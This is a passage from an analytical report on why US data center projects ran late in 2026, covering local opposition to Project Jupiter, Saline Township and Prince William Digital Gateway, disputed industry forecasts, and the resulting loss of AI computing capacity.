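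If the developer had borrowed the whole $18 billion at 7%, it would owe about $105 million a month in interest, which the formula for a late opening already includes. Blue Owl and its lenders would therefore need the rent to start on time, while Oracle would prefer not to pay it until the chips were running.

Oracle's case probably depends on which setback caused the delay. Oracle had much less control over the land commissioner's refusal than over the failed turbine applications, because it had publicly supported the turbines and helped choose their replacement. Blue Owl could also argue that anyone building a private gas plant in 2026 should have expected objections.

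Oracle's shares fell about 4% that morning as investors reacted to the notice, and the project's debt was trading below face value, according to Duprey (2026), in *Oracle Declares Force Majeure on $165 Billion Project Jupiter Data Center*. The discount on the debt may also have reflected wider worries about Oracle's borrowing, and neither price drop measures what local opposition cost.

### How much of Project Jupiter's delay did opponents cause?

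Knuhtsen and colleagues blame the delay on emissions caps set just under the threshold, the need for a new pipeline, and organized opposition that slowed every step. The dates make it possible to partly separate these causes.

| Setback | Effect on the schedule | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine applications | Five months spent on a plan the developers dropped | The project's design |
| Hearing on the fuel-cell permit | About 12 weeks | Opponents and the lawmakers who backed a hearing |
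| Supreme Court hold | Up to seven weeks | Opponents' lawsuits |
| Request for a later hearing | Not yet known | The state and the developers |
| Pipeline | Five and a half months by Transwestern's estimate; first power in 2029 by SemiAnalysis's | The land commissioner, and the missing historic clearance |

The 12 weeks are an estimate, counted from around the start of September to the November 23 deadline. The state had allowed 90 days to decide on the turbine applications once they were complete, and the same period for the fuel cells would have ended around the start of September. The Supreme Court's hold did not cause the 12 weeks, because the November deadline was already in place in July, before the hold. But the hold prevented the September hearing, which left less time to meet the deadline.

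Opponents did not cause the five months the developers lost on the turbines. The department had objected to the caps in December, before public comments led it to postpone its decision. The comments and the hearing may have hurried the change of plan by showing that the turbine permits would not come in time, but the developers would still have had to find turbines to buy.

The pipeline is harder to judge. The land commissioner made her own decision, though she was responding to some of the same concerns as the residents. If she had approved the route in March, the missing historic clearance could still have pushed the project into a full federal review. But Transwestern might have obtained that clearance sooner with a settled route.

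These delays also ran at the same time. Even if the state had issued the air permit in September, the campus would have had no pipeline until February 2027 at the earliest. The developers could have started building the power plant in the fall and perhaps run part of it on trucked gas, so the permit fight did set them back. Up to November, they had probably lost a few months of preparation rather than of full operation.

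If the campus does not open until 2029, the pipeline will have caused most of the delay. Opponents would be partly responsible for that, but so would the developers, whose plan to open a multibillion-dollar campus depended on a single pipeline that did not yet have a route.

### Saline Township, Michigan

The Michigan campus got through its local dispute much faster. The developer Related Digital wanted to build on farmland in Saline Township, which has about 2,300 people and is near Ann Arbor. In September 2025 the elected township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the land. Residents had urged the board to refuse but did not vote on the project themselves.

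Within days, Related Digital and the landowners sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning, which means leaving no place for a legitimate use of land. Michigan law forbids this if the area has a demonstrated need for the use and a suitable place to put it. The developer would not have had this argument in every state.

The township might have won, because courts seldom overturn zoning decisions and Related Digital would have had to prove that the area needed a data center. But it would have had to pay for a long case against a much richer opponent, and if it lost, it might have had to accept the data center with fewer conditions. Township officials said they could not afford the fight, and in October the board agreed to settle.

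The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement that binds both sides as a court order once a judge approves it. It let Related Digital build without winning a new rezoning vote. In return, the company promised about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local purposes, and agreed to a cooling system that reuses its water. A neighbor later tried to join the case and challenge the settlement, but the judge refused.

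At the end of October, OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announced that the site would be part of Stargate, which also includes Project Jupiter. The campus will draw about 1.4 GW. At JLL's average of $11.3 million per MW, the buildings alone would cost $15.8 billion, so the announced $16 billion probably doesn't include most of the chips.

The campus will get its electricity from the utility DTE instead of a private gas plant. State regulators approved DTE's contracts for the project in December 2025 without the full hearing that Attorney General Dana Nessel wanted. Oracle agreed to supply batteries to support its load, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Opponents could object to the effect on electricity bills, but the project did not depend on a new pipeline that a single state official could refuse.

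The board's refusal delayed the project by about a month. The known cost of ending the dispute was the $14 million, less than 0.1% of the announced budget, plus the company's legal fees. Construction was under way in 2026. A campus this size takes years to finish, so other delays are still possible, but the township has given up its main power to stop it.

### Prince William Digital Gateway, Virginia

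Opponents of the Digital Gateway lost the vote on the project but won in court. Compass and QTS planned up to 37 buildings with 1.7 GW of capacity on about 2,100 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, a Civil War site.

Prince William County's supervisors approved the rezoning 4–3, with one abstention, in December 2023 after a meeting that lasted about 27 hours. Two of the eight supervisors, including the chair, were about to leave office. A month earlier, voters had elected a new chair, Deshundra Jefferson, who opposed the project.

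Residents sued in January 2024 and won because the county had not properly advertised the rezoning hearing in a newspaper on the timetable Virginia law requires. Their successful argument had little to do with the battlefield, noise or electricity. In August 2025 a judge declared the rezoning void from the start, and the Court of Appeals of Virginia upheld the decision in spring 2026.

The ruling mattered so much because it sent the decision back to a different board, whose members were less friendly to data centers. The county could have corrected the mistake in the newspaper notice by advertising a new hearing and voting again, for far less than the developers had already spent. But the county had unanimously rejected the Dulles South campus, so a second approval was far from certain.

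Compass withdrew from the project after the appeal failed. QTS had lost its rezoning in the same case, so it could build only if it won a further appeal or obtained a new approval.

Together, the developers had spent tens of millions of dollars. Knuhtsen and colleagues group Compass's withdrawal with those of other early projects that had no equipment on order or grid connection agreement. The developers lost more than two years between the county's vote and the appeal ruling but had no finished buildings waiting for power.

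### How do the three cases compare?

| | Project Jupiter | Saline Township | Digital Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Oracle and OpenAI | Oracle and OpenAI | Tenants of Compass and QTS |
| Approximate size | 2.4 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.7 GW |
| Stage of the main challenge | Power permits and pipeline, during construction | Rezoning | After rezoning, before construction |
| Main legal weapon | Permit objections, lawsuits and refusal of a route | The board's vote, then the developer's zoning lawsuit | A lawsuit over hearing notices |
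| Money already committed | $18 billion in loans, not necessarily all drawn | Mainly land rights, planning and lawyers | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Time lost | None, according to Oracle; 18 months or more, according to SemiAnalysis | About a month | More than two years |
| Status in late 2026 | Buildings without power | Under construction | No valid rezoning; Compass has withdrawn |

The Digital Gateway's opponents came closest to a complete victory, but they caused a fairly small loss. Project Jupiter's opponents have not stopped construction, but they could cost the developers and lenders much more because those companies had committed so much before the fight was over. A month without power at a nearly finished campus can easily cost more than everything Compass and QTS spent in Virginia.

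The legal means of opposing a project mattered as well as the timing. Saline Township's refusal was the clearest of the three, but the developer could challenge it under a state law and threaten the township with costs it could not afford. Opponents in Prince William only had to prove that the county had skipped a required step, not that the data centers were a bad idea. In New Mexico, the land commissioner had no authority over the data center itself, but she controlled something the campus needed.

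Only one of the campuses in New Mexico and Michigan has power on the way. Their power sources explain this difference better than Oracle's experience with local governments does, because Oracle is the main tenant at both. A private gas plant let Project Jupiter avoid the wait for a large grid connection, but the plant needed an air permit, a pipeline and land for the pipeline's route, and each gave opponents another chance to slow it down.

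The developers in New Mexico also put up buildings before they had secured any of these. If they had waited for their permits, the same opposition would have cost them far less, but the campus would have opened much later even if nobody had objected.

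## How much of the delay in 2026 is due to local opposition?

The claim that half of all planned US data center builds were running late began as a forecast for the whole world, and the firm behind it ranked electricity above local opposition as a cause. Martindale's April article put the claim beside a list of council votes and moratoriums, which could easily lead readers to conclude that residents had delayed half the country's data centers.

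### How did a forecast become a fact?

Sightline Climate, a firm that sells data on energy projects, published *Data center outlook* (Wang 2026) on February 24. The report counted 777 data centers of more than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW of that was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although a large data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build.

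Wang expected 30% to 50% of the 16 GW to open late. This was a judgment based on 2025, not a count of late projects. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was delayed, and the developers of another 10% of projects moved their dates back without much notice. Even if half of the 16 GW opened late, the remaining 8 GW would exceed the nearly 6 GW that developers opened in 2025, and Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track to set another record.

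Sightline Climate's press release described the forecast as global. On April 1, a Bloomberg article on the American industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts used the firm's data for the United States alone. It put expected US capacity for 2026 at about 12 GW, with roughly a third under construction. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* then used the past tense in its headline, although its text still read "projected to be delayed or canceled". TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* also has a definite headline and a cautious text. TechSpot presented the 140 projects as American and wrote that only about half of recent projects were meeting their completion targets, but Sightline's figures for 2025 imply a share closer to two-thirds or three-quarters.

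In February, only nine of the 777 projects in Sightline's database were canceled. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar 2026) reports Wang's view that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead, so some of the delayed projects may never open, though nobody had counted them as canceled.

A month before Sightline's report, *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* (Robb, 2026) made a different claim about "half", drawing on a study by the Uptime Institute, a data center research and certification body. That claim is about whether projects will be built at all, whereas Sightline's is about whether they will open on time.

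### Where did Sightline rank local opposition?

Latitude Media, which interviewed Wang, lists the causes of delay as power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, in that order. Hiar puts community opposition second, ahead of equipment. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) attributes the expected delays only to power and equipment, and Wang's own summary discusses the power bottleneck at length without mentioning residents. All four accounts put power first, and none estimates how much of the delay each cause accounts for.

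Local opposition can be an important reason why projects are canceled but only a minor cause of delays in 2026. Sightline's Wang told Latitude Media that community resistance was "now a true material driver of attrition", meaning that it was causing planned projects to be dropped. Her example was a $1 billion data center in Michigan that a local official had linked to Meta. The developers withdrew their rezoning application in December 2025 after months of protest. Without zoning by then, the project had almost no chance of opening in 2026, so its loss hardly affects that year's deliveries.

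Sightline's count of nine cancellations probably understates the effect of local opposition. Heatmap Pro found at least 25 in 2025 alone. Sightline's size threshold and 2024 starting date may explain part of the gap, but its database may also have missed some cancelled projects.

### Is Currence a second source?

In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that the energy intelligence firm Currence expected 30% to 50% of the year's large-scale capacity to open late. This is the same forecast that Currence made under its former name, Sightline Climate. Its founders, Zou and Taylor, announced the new name in a newsletter, *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, and the startup profile *19. Currence* (2026) dates the change to June.

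The July article also has the same figures as in February: 777 projects, 190 GW announced, 16 GW due in 2026, 5 GW under construction and 11 GW with no visible progress. Five months of construction would have changed at least some of those numbers. Zou and Taylor also wrote that Currence was by then tracking more than 1,000 announced projects, so the list of 777 was out of date by the company's own count.

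The July report therefore isn't independent confirmation, but SoftwareSeni's *Why US AI Data Centre Delays and Cancellations Persist Despite Record Investment* cites "Sightline Climate and Currence" for the 30–50% range as though they were two firms. A similar figure appears in Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), which announces a white paper written with the financial firm Marex. The announcement doesn't name the source of the project data, so this estimate may not be independent either.

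### What did SemiAnalysis object to?

The most detailed criticism came on June 18 from SemiAnalysis, in the same article that traced Project Jupiter's permits. Knuhtsen and colleagues first object to Sightline's list of projects, which they think consists mostly of large, publicly announced ones. Such a list misses much of what hyperscalers build for themselves and includes many hopeful plans from inexperienced developers. SemiAnalysis, which checks sites against satellite images, counted more than 5 GW that the two largest hyperscalers alone had under construction for their own use. Other developers were building many more gigawatts.

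Their other objection is about dates. Most of the capacity that Sightline flagged, they argue, was never going to open in 2026:

- Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026. Satellite images show no work there, and the company's website has little on it except a contact button.
- APR Energy said in June 2025 that the first phase of a 400 MW campus in Texas was slated for early 2026. It was still looking for a developer and a customer.
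- Cloudburst is building a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, where the city council refused a different project. It planned to open only 50 MW in 2026, but some public estimates list the full 1.2 GW for that year. Anyone using those estimates will record 1,150 MW of delay that never happened.

SemiAnalysis expects projects like these to open in 2028 or later. It treats a project as fairly safe only when the developer has at least two of three things: land, a source of power, and permits. Because it had never expected the speculative projects to open in 2026, their failure did not change its forecast. In the six months to June, its estimate of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and its estimate for colocation changed by less than 5%.

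Several of the delays the article describes were unrelated to residents. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to finish the first 50 MW of a data center for the cloud company Nebius in four months, but the job took 10 or 11. Late deliveries added two months, and installing the cooling equipment took longer than expected. In Denton, Texas, Core Scientific fell behind on 250 MW for CoreWeave because of permits, bad weather and a redesign to suit Nvidia's newer servers.

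Knuhtsen and colleagues regard opposition as a serious threat to only a few projects. It rarely slows a project that is funded and under construction, although it did slow Project Jupiter. It often blocks rezonings for projects that are still only proposals. They found no advanced projects in the four Indiana counties whose moratoriums they checked. Maine, whose legislature had voted for a statewide moratorium, had less than 5 MW of data center capacity planned.

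### Which firm is closer to the truth?

Sightline's own figures support one of SemiAnalysis's criticisms. If 30% to 50% of 16 GW opens late, then 8 to 11 GW opens on time. Only 5 GW was under construction in February, so another 3 to 6 GW would have had to go from no visible work to finished buildings in ten months, which is faster than Sightline's own estimate of a normal build. Either the forecast was too optimistic or, more likely, the 5 GW figure was too low.

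But SemiAnalysis's steady forecast is limited evidence that data centers are opening when their developers promised, because it shows only that the firm's own expectations changed little. If a company announces 300 MW for 2026 and SemiAnalysis already expects it in 2028, Sightline will record a delay while SemiAnalysis's forecast stays the same. Sites that finish early can also offset sites that finish late. The six months ended in June, when local governments were adopting moratoriums at the fastest rate on record.

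The investment bank Jefferies counted twice as much US capacity due in 2026 as Sightline did, and about three times as much under construction, according to The Register. The satellite data firm SynMax told the Financial Times in April that 40% of US projects due in 2026 were at risk of running more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. SemiAnalysis's figure in the table comes from *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) and is the capacity the firm expects to open, rather than the capacity developers have promised.

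| Source | Area | Capacity for 2026, GW | Under construction, GW | Late or at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February | World | 16 | 5 | 30–50% |
| Sightline data in Bloomberg, April | US | 12 | About 4 | Nearly half |
| SynMax, April | US | – | – | 40% of projects |
| Jefferies, June | US | 24 | 12 | – |
| SemiAnalysis, June | US | 21 | – | – |

Jefferies' numbers partly support both sides. Sightline seems to have missed much of the construction under way, perhaps two-thirds. But half of the capacity scheduled for 2026 had not started construction by June, and a building takes a year or more, so nearly all of that half will be late. It is hard to see how 21 GW could open in the US in 2026 if only 12 GW was under construction halfway through the year. The firms may be measuring capacity differently. For example, some may include expansions of existing campuses, or count a site's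 total power rather than the power available to its servers.

SynMax's evidence is also mixed. In April it published images of a 1.4 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, that was due in the second half of the year. They showed six cleared plots, with signs of construction on only one. Both companies denied that the campus was late. By June, SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) reported that several projects due in the next few quarters were ahead of public expectations, while about 4.5 GW had slipped to late 2027.

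All of these firms have commercial interests. In June, Currence launched a product that scores whether announced projects are real, and that product is worth more if many projects are not. SemiAnalysis sells a private model to investors and technology companies. It advertises the model throughout its article and calls rival estimates "vibe-coded", or thrown together with AI, but offers no evidence that Sightline's database was made that way. SemiAnalysis and Sightline both use AI to collect documents and analysts to interpret them.

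Sightline and SemiAnalysis disagree less than their tone suggests. Sightline's founders, Zou and Taylor, themselves expect about half of announced US capacity never to be built. But they have not conceded that the 5 GW figure was too low, and Sightline repeated it in July, a month after SemiAnalysis disputed it. Sightline is probably right that developers' dates are unreliable, and SemiAnalysis is probably right that the projects that matter most in 2026 are in better shape than the headlines implied.

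### What had happened by December?

There is no final count for the year yet, but partial evidence suggests that construction is booming even though some buildings are late. The Register's *NIMBY pushback begins to bite US datacenter buildout* reports that construction in the main US markets fell in the second half of 2025, for the first time since 2020, and that the property firm CBRE blamed permitting, zoning and power. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that construction then reached a record in the first half of 2026. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest market for construction, even though almost 40 local governments in Georgia had approved moratoriums by August. Only 1.4% of the space in the main markets was vacant, so tenants were taking nearly everything that opened.

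New proposals also kept coming. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 proposals worldwide for data centers of more than 100 MW in six months. In October, SemiAnalysis's *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) put total capacity under construction at 60 GW, including buildings due in later years.

In November, SemiAnalysis sharply cut its forecast of spending on AI chips for later years but hardly changed its 2026 estimates, according to 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*. The steady 2026 forecast doesn't prove that data centers were finished on time, because a company can buy chips before it has anywhere to put them. Microsoft said in October that some third-party capacity was late, though it lowered its expected spending by only about 3%.

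### What else makes data centers late?

Electricity is the largest cause of delay in almost every account. According to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, about 600 GW of proposed US projects are seeking power, while 183 GW have signed agreements with utilities. SemiAnalysis is scornful of the headlines about delays but agrees that the grid can't keep up. It estimates that US grids add only about 15 GW of dependable supply a year, which data centers must share with factories and homes, according to 李's Chinese summary of its research, *SemiAnalysis：美国电网容量2027年或转负，AI数据中心被迫走向"自备电源"时代*. Some utilities promised developers hundreds of megawatts for 2027 and later told them to wait until 2029 or beyond, and utilities usually owe nothing for such changes.

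The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie also blames the grid for a slowdown in new plans. *‘A bend in the trajectory’* (Munis, 2026) reports that developers added 25 GW to their pipelines in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter. A Bloom Energy survey, covered in ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*, also found that a shortage of power is holding developers back. Bloom has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells fuel cells to companies that cannot get a grid connection, but firms that don't sell fuel cells have found the same.

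**Transformers and other electrical equipment** account for less than 10% of a data center's cost, but the building can't open without them. The wait for a large transformer was 24 to 30 months before 2020 and can now reach five years, according to the Sightline data that Bloomberg used. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that some transformer components alone take three to five years. Hyperscalers cope by ordering long before construction starts and by buying, often quietly, from Chinese manufacturers. Smaller developers can rarely do the same.

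A developer that gives up on the grid may wait as long for gas turbines as it would have for a grid connection. Tom's Hardware reports that suppliers expected to deliver some 2025 orders between 2028 and 2030. SemiAnalysis thinks this problem has proved easier to solve than many feared, because companies such as Bloom and the engine maker Wärtsilä offer alternatives.

Construction executives told the Financial Times that sites were short of electricians and pipefitters. Such a shortage affects projects that already have permits and power, so it can explain delays in 2026 better than zoning disputes can.

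**Finance.** Suppliers of on-site power systems now commonly ask for 10% to 15% of the price in advance, and a developer without the cash loses its place in the queue, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Financing may matter more for data centers that open later. 456X Semi-AI reports that when SemiAnalysis cut its chip forecasts in November, it ranked slower revenue growth at AI companies and tighter financing above the midterm elections as reasons for the cut.

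### Why can't the causes be added up?

Most late projects have several problems at once. Suppose residents' objections hold up a permit for 9 months, the transformer arrives 12 months late and the grid connection is 18 months late. The delays add up to 39 months, but the building may open only 18 months late because the developer waits for all three at the same time. Without the objections, it would still open 18 months late.

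The delay due to objections can depend on the sequence of the work. If the developer can't order the transformer until it has the permit, the three-month permit delay comes before the 18-month grid delay, for a total of 21 months. The objections then account for three months, because the grid connection would have delayed the project by 18 months even without them.

| How the work proceeds | Delay, months | Delay without objections | Delay with the grid connection on time |
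|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Transformer ordered after the permit | 21 | 18 | 21 |

A tracker that listed a single cause for each late project would list the grid in the first case and could list almost anything in the second. Measuring the effect of opposition properly would require knowing each developer's schedule and what would have happened if nobody had objected.

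The labels given to causes of delay are also unreliable. In October 2026 the Australian company NextDC cut its revenue forecast by A$140 million because of a late power supply to a data center in Melbourne. The electrical work had stopped because of resistance to the installation of 15-meter power poles, according to Radar Digital's *NextDC reduces revenue forecast by A$ 140 million after electrical delay* (2026). That delay could correctly be listed under either power or opposition.

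Power shortages also create opposition. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) links developers' trouble with the grid to their trouble with the public, since higher electricity bills are one of the public's main complaints. According to Patrizio, anger over bills has led some governments to make data centers supply their own power. The developer then needs turbines or fuel cells, and often an air permit that residents can object to.

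### How large could the share from opposition be?

The best reason to think local opposition caused little of the delay in 2026 is that most of it came too late to hold up data centers due that year. The median data center takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, according to Business Report, so one due in December 2026 had to clear its land by about June 2025 and would normally have had its zoning by then. Local moratoriums were still rare that month. Lawsuits and disputes over outstanding permits could still delay some of these projects.

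Heatmap Pro's count gives a rough upper limit on the share of late projects that local opposition could explain. About 13% of the planned data centers it was tracking faced opposition. If projects due in 2026 were just as likely to be contested, and residents delayed every contested one, opposition would account for between a quarter and two-fifths of the late projects in Sightline's forecast. The real share must be well below that, because many contested projects open on time and projects close to opening are usually past their main local fight.

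SemiAnalysis's count suggests a lower figure. In October, the firm attributed delays at three projects, totaling 2.3 GW, to local restrictions. Even if all three had been due in 2026, they would equal 11% of the 21 GW the firm expected to open in the US that year. The count leaves out lawsuits and most permit disputes, but it includes capacity due later. A reasonable guess is that opposition caused a tenth of the year's delay, and a share as high as a third would be hard to defend.

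Neither calculation includes projects that opponents had already stopped, because an abandoned project no longer has an opening date and so isn't counted as late. The first buildings of the Digital Gateway, for example, might have opened in 2026 if the December 2023 rezoning had survived in court.

Local opposition will likely account for a larger share of the delay to buildings due in later years, because many of those still need approval. After the midterm elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned US capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). This is close to Sightline's 190 GW only by coincidence, since Sightline counted all the capacity it was tracking worldwide, while Orennia counted US capacity that politics might affect. If SemiAnalysis is right about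 speculative projects, much of Orennia's 191 GW would never open even if every council approved it.

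## How much computing capacity does AI lose?

The number of AI accelerators a data center can run is its power capacity divided by the power each accelerator needs, including its share of the cooling and networking. If each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts (kW), 1 gigawatt (GW) runs 500,000 of them.

Nvidia's newest chips need nearly twice as much power. Foxconn estimates that a 1 GW data center could hold up to 3,557 racks of Vera Rubin chips. With 72 chips in each rack, the site would run about 256,000 chips at 3.9 kW each. The 200 MW data center that San Marcos refused could have run about 51,000.

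Each new chip is much faster than the last, so a site with fewer chips can do more work. Analysts therefore often express compute as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, an older chip. Epoch AI projects that Project Jupiter will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s. If the campus draws about 2.4 GW, that is roughly 2.1 million per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs between July and September 2026 at about 800,000 chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Delaying one gigawatt of capacity therefore keeps about as much compute offline as Broadcom shipped in those three months.

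### How much new capacity is coming?

The industry may add more than 50 GW worldwide in 2027, with nearly half of it at an advanced stage of construction, according to a SemiAnalysis forecast that Davis and Olson cited in October 2026. They put the forecast straight after a sentence about US development, so it reads like a US figure. Barkin and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, expect 33.8 GW in the 20 US states with the most capacity due that year, and about three-quarters of that is already under construction. Tom's Hardware gives the firm's 2027 figure as 38 GW, which seems to be its total for the whole country. One delayed gigawatt would be 2% of global additions or 2.6% of US additions.

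The "nearly half" figure is probably too low. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found more than 24 GW at 40 campuses, most of them more than halfway finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside. They were also tracking several hundred other well-advanced sites. The investor Brad Gerstner has said that only about 25 GW will open in 2027, which he called a hunch. He can be right only if almost nothing opens beyond those 40 campuses, or if many of them run late. His doubt is understandable, though, because the whole world had built roughly 50 GW up to 2024.

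Barkin and colleagues expect the US to add 62.2 GW in 2028. The table compares these forecasts with the capacity that opponents or governments have held up. Each percentage is calculated as if all of the held-up capacity was due in that one year.

| Capacity held up | GW | Vera Rubin accelerators | Share of US additions in 2027 | Share of US additions in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Marcos refusal | 0.2 | 51,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
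| New York's permit pause | Nearly 1 | 256,000 | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Local restrictions, SemiAnalysis's October count | 2.3 | 590,000 | 6% | 4% |
| Cancellations in 2025, Heatmap Pro | 4.7 | 1.2 million | 12% | 8% |

The rows may overlap, and the 2.3 GW leaves out the Texas permit freeze.

Heatmap Pro's total for 2026, more than $260 billion of cancelled projects, is harder to convert to gigawatts. It would be about 23 GW if the budgets covered only the buildings, at JLL's average cost, or about 5.5 GW if they also covered the chips, at Foxconn's cost. Announced budgets are a mixture of the two, so the total is probably somewhere in between. Even the lower figure is 9% of the US additions expected in 2028, though many of the cancelled projects would never have opened anyway.

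### Why is 2028 more exposed than 2027?

Most projects that councils refused in 2026 had not started construction, so most would have opened in 2028 or later. Steady deliveries of new capacity in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that later supply is safe, and the same is largely true for 2027. Construction has not started on most of the capacity due in 2028, and much of it still needs permits.

The November elections made that a bigger problem. Before the vote, Barkin and colleagues estimated how much of the capacity due in 2028 would be in states whose governor wanted a pause. Their estimate was roughly 30 GW, about half of the national total for that year, if the more restrictive candidate won every race, and 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidate did.

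Supporters of a pause then won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or already imposed a pause. These states hold 158.6 GW of planned capacity, 88.4 GW of it in Texas. Thomas writes for Cleanview, a firm that sells data on data center projects. His total is five times the 30 GW because it includes projects due in any year, many of them speculative.

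Most of these governors said that a pause would last until their state had written new rules, and none promised a permanent ban. Pauses are less likely to affect the 56.7 GW already under construction nationwide. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants a moratorium until the legislature acts. Republicans still control the state senate 19–12, so new rules will require a deal with them.

If the Texas permit freeze lasts eight months, it could push at most roughly 12 GW of capacity from 2028 into 2029, about a fifth of the US additions expected in 2028. Texas accounts for close to 30% of those additions, or about 18 GW. The estimate assumes that every Texas project due that year slips by the full eight months and that openings were spread evenly over the year, so two-thirds of the 18 GW would move into 2029.

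The effect on AI would be smaller than a fifth, because AI companies use every open data center, not just the newest. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the US will add about 121 GW from 2026 through 2028. Without the 12 GW, the capacity added by the end of 2028 would be 10% lower. The actual effect should be smaller still, since some projects already have permits and others have slack in their schedules.

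SemiAnalysis's own estimate after the election was less drastic. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that the firm now expects delays to 5.8 GW of US capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That is about 12% of the capacity due in those twelve months, assuming the forecasts above are spread evenly over each year. Regulatory setbacks reduced the 2028 figure further, but the article doesn't give the amount. It also doesn't attribute the 5.8 GW to any single cause, so local opposition may account for only part of it.

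All these percentages depend on forecasts that could be badly wrong. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* reports that in July BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, raised its estimate of US data center demand in 2035 to 194 GW, 83% higher than its estimate six months earlier. BloombergNEF analyst Nathalie Limandibhratha showed a gap of about 100 GW between firms' forecasts. She considered public opposition a factor but not yet a major one, with 20 projects canceled that year and far more moving ahead. If SemiAnalysis's forecast of 62.2 GW for 2028 is too high, some of the capacity that a pause appears to delay would have been late or never built anyway.

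### Does a refused data center open somewhere else?

If a developer moves a refused project to another county, AI loses some time but keeps most of the capacity. Take a 1 GW data center over the five years after its planned opening. If nobody ever builds it, AI loses five gigawatt-years of capacity. If the developer builds it elsewhere and opens it a year late, AI loses one. Suppose councils refuse ten such projects, of which seven open elsewhere a year late and three are never built. The total loss is 22 gigawatt-years out of 50, and the three unbuilt projects account for about two-thirds of it.

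Nobody has measured what proportion of refused or withdrawn projects move elsewhere. The trackers count refusals and withdrawals, but their published totals don't show whether the developer then tried another site. Some projects do relocate, including the Memphis project and Tract's campus in Arizona. Relae's July list classes only three of its 46 projects as withdrawn and revised, but that is a minimum, because developers have little reason to announce that a new proposal was moved from another town.

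How long a move takes depends mainly on how soon the new site can get electricity. The developer can take its money, its designs and perhaps its tenant to a new site, but it loses its place in the old utility's queue for power. If the new site has power available, the move might delay the project by a year. If the developer has to wait four years in a new queue, the tenant will probably look elsewhere, and the developer may abandon the project.

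Until 2026, a developer could often avoid the queue for a grid connection by building a gas plant on site. If a governor pauses air permits, developers can't build these plants anywhere in the state, so moving to another county no longer helps.

Thomas's figures imply a national pipeline of roughly 385 GW. About 41% of it is in the nine states with a pause, and another 18% is in states where the winning candidate wants to change tax breaks or other rules. That leaves about 160 GW elsewhere, more than the 100 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2027 and 2028 together. Developers have proposed far more than anyone expects them to build, so losing a proposal usually matters little. The loss matters much more when the site has a signed power agreement and a tenant, because few other sites can replace it quickly.

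Projects can also move abroad. SemiAnalysis's forecasts put about 12 GW outside the US in 2027, a quarter of the global total, so other countries could take some of the displaced American projects but not most of them. Data centers also face opposition abroad. In Finland, public protests prompted an environmental review that stopped construction at two Google sites, according to The Week. When a project leaves Ohio for another country, Ohio and the US lose it, but AI companies can generally still use the compute.

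### How tight is the market?

Losing a site matters more when little other capacity is available. CBRE found that 1.4% of the 10.9 GW of capacity in the main US markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, as Vincent reported. That is only about 150 MW, spread over several metropolitan areas, and even combined it would have been too little to replace the San Marcos project. CBRE also listed local approvals, along with power and fiber connections, among the constraints on new sites. Its figures describe the rental market, so they leave out the huge campuses that hyperscalers build for themselves.

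Companies were still short of compute in the fall. Microsoft could not meet demand, and compute available within months could rent for about four times the usual price.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks the shortage will last. In *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, 龙 reports Patel's argument that each new model can do many more useful tasks than the one before it, so demand grows faster than anyone can install chips. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic alone to use more than 100 GW by 2030. AI companies already charge for priority. Anthropic's fast mode for its coding tool costs much more than the normal mode, and OpenAI offers a paid priority queue. Both can ration capacity by price, although a company with plenty of chips might also charge extra for speed.

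By November there were signs that the shortage could ease. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips over 2027–2030 by about $1.6 trillion, and 456X Semi-AI attributes most of the reduction to falling prices rather than to fewer chips. One of the main reasons for the cut was slower growth in AI companies' revenue, which might mean that customers wanted less AI. The slowdown could also be a result of the shortage, if the companies had too little compute to serve everyone who wanted to buy.

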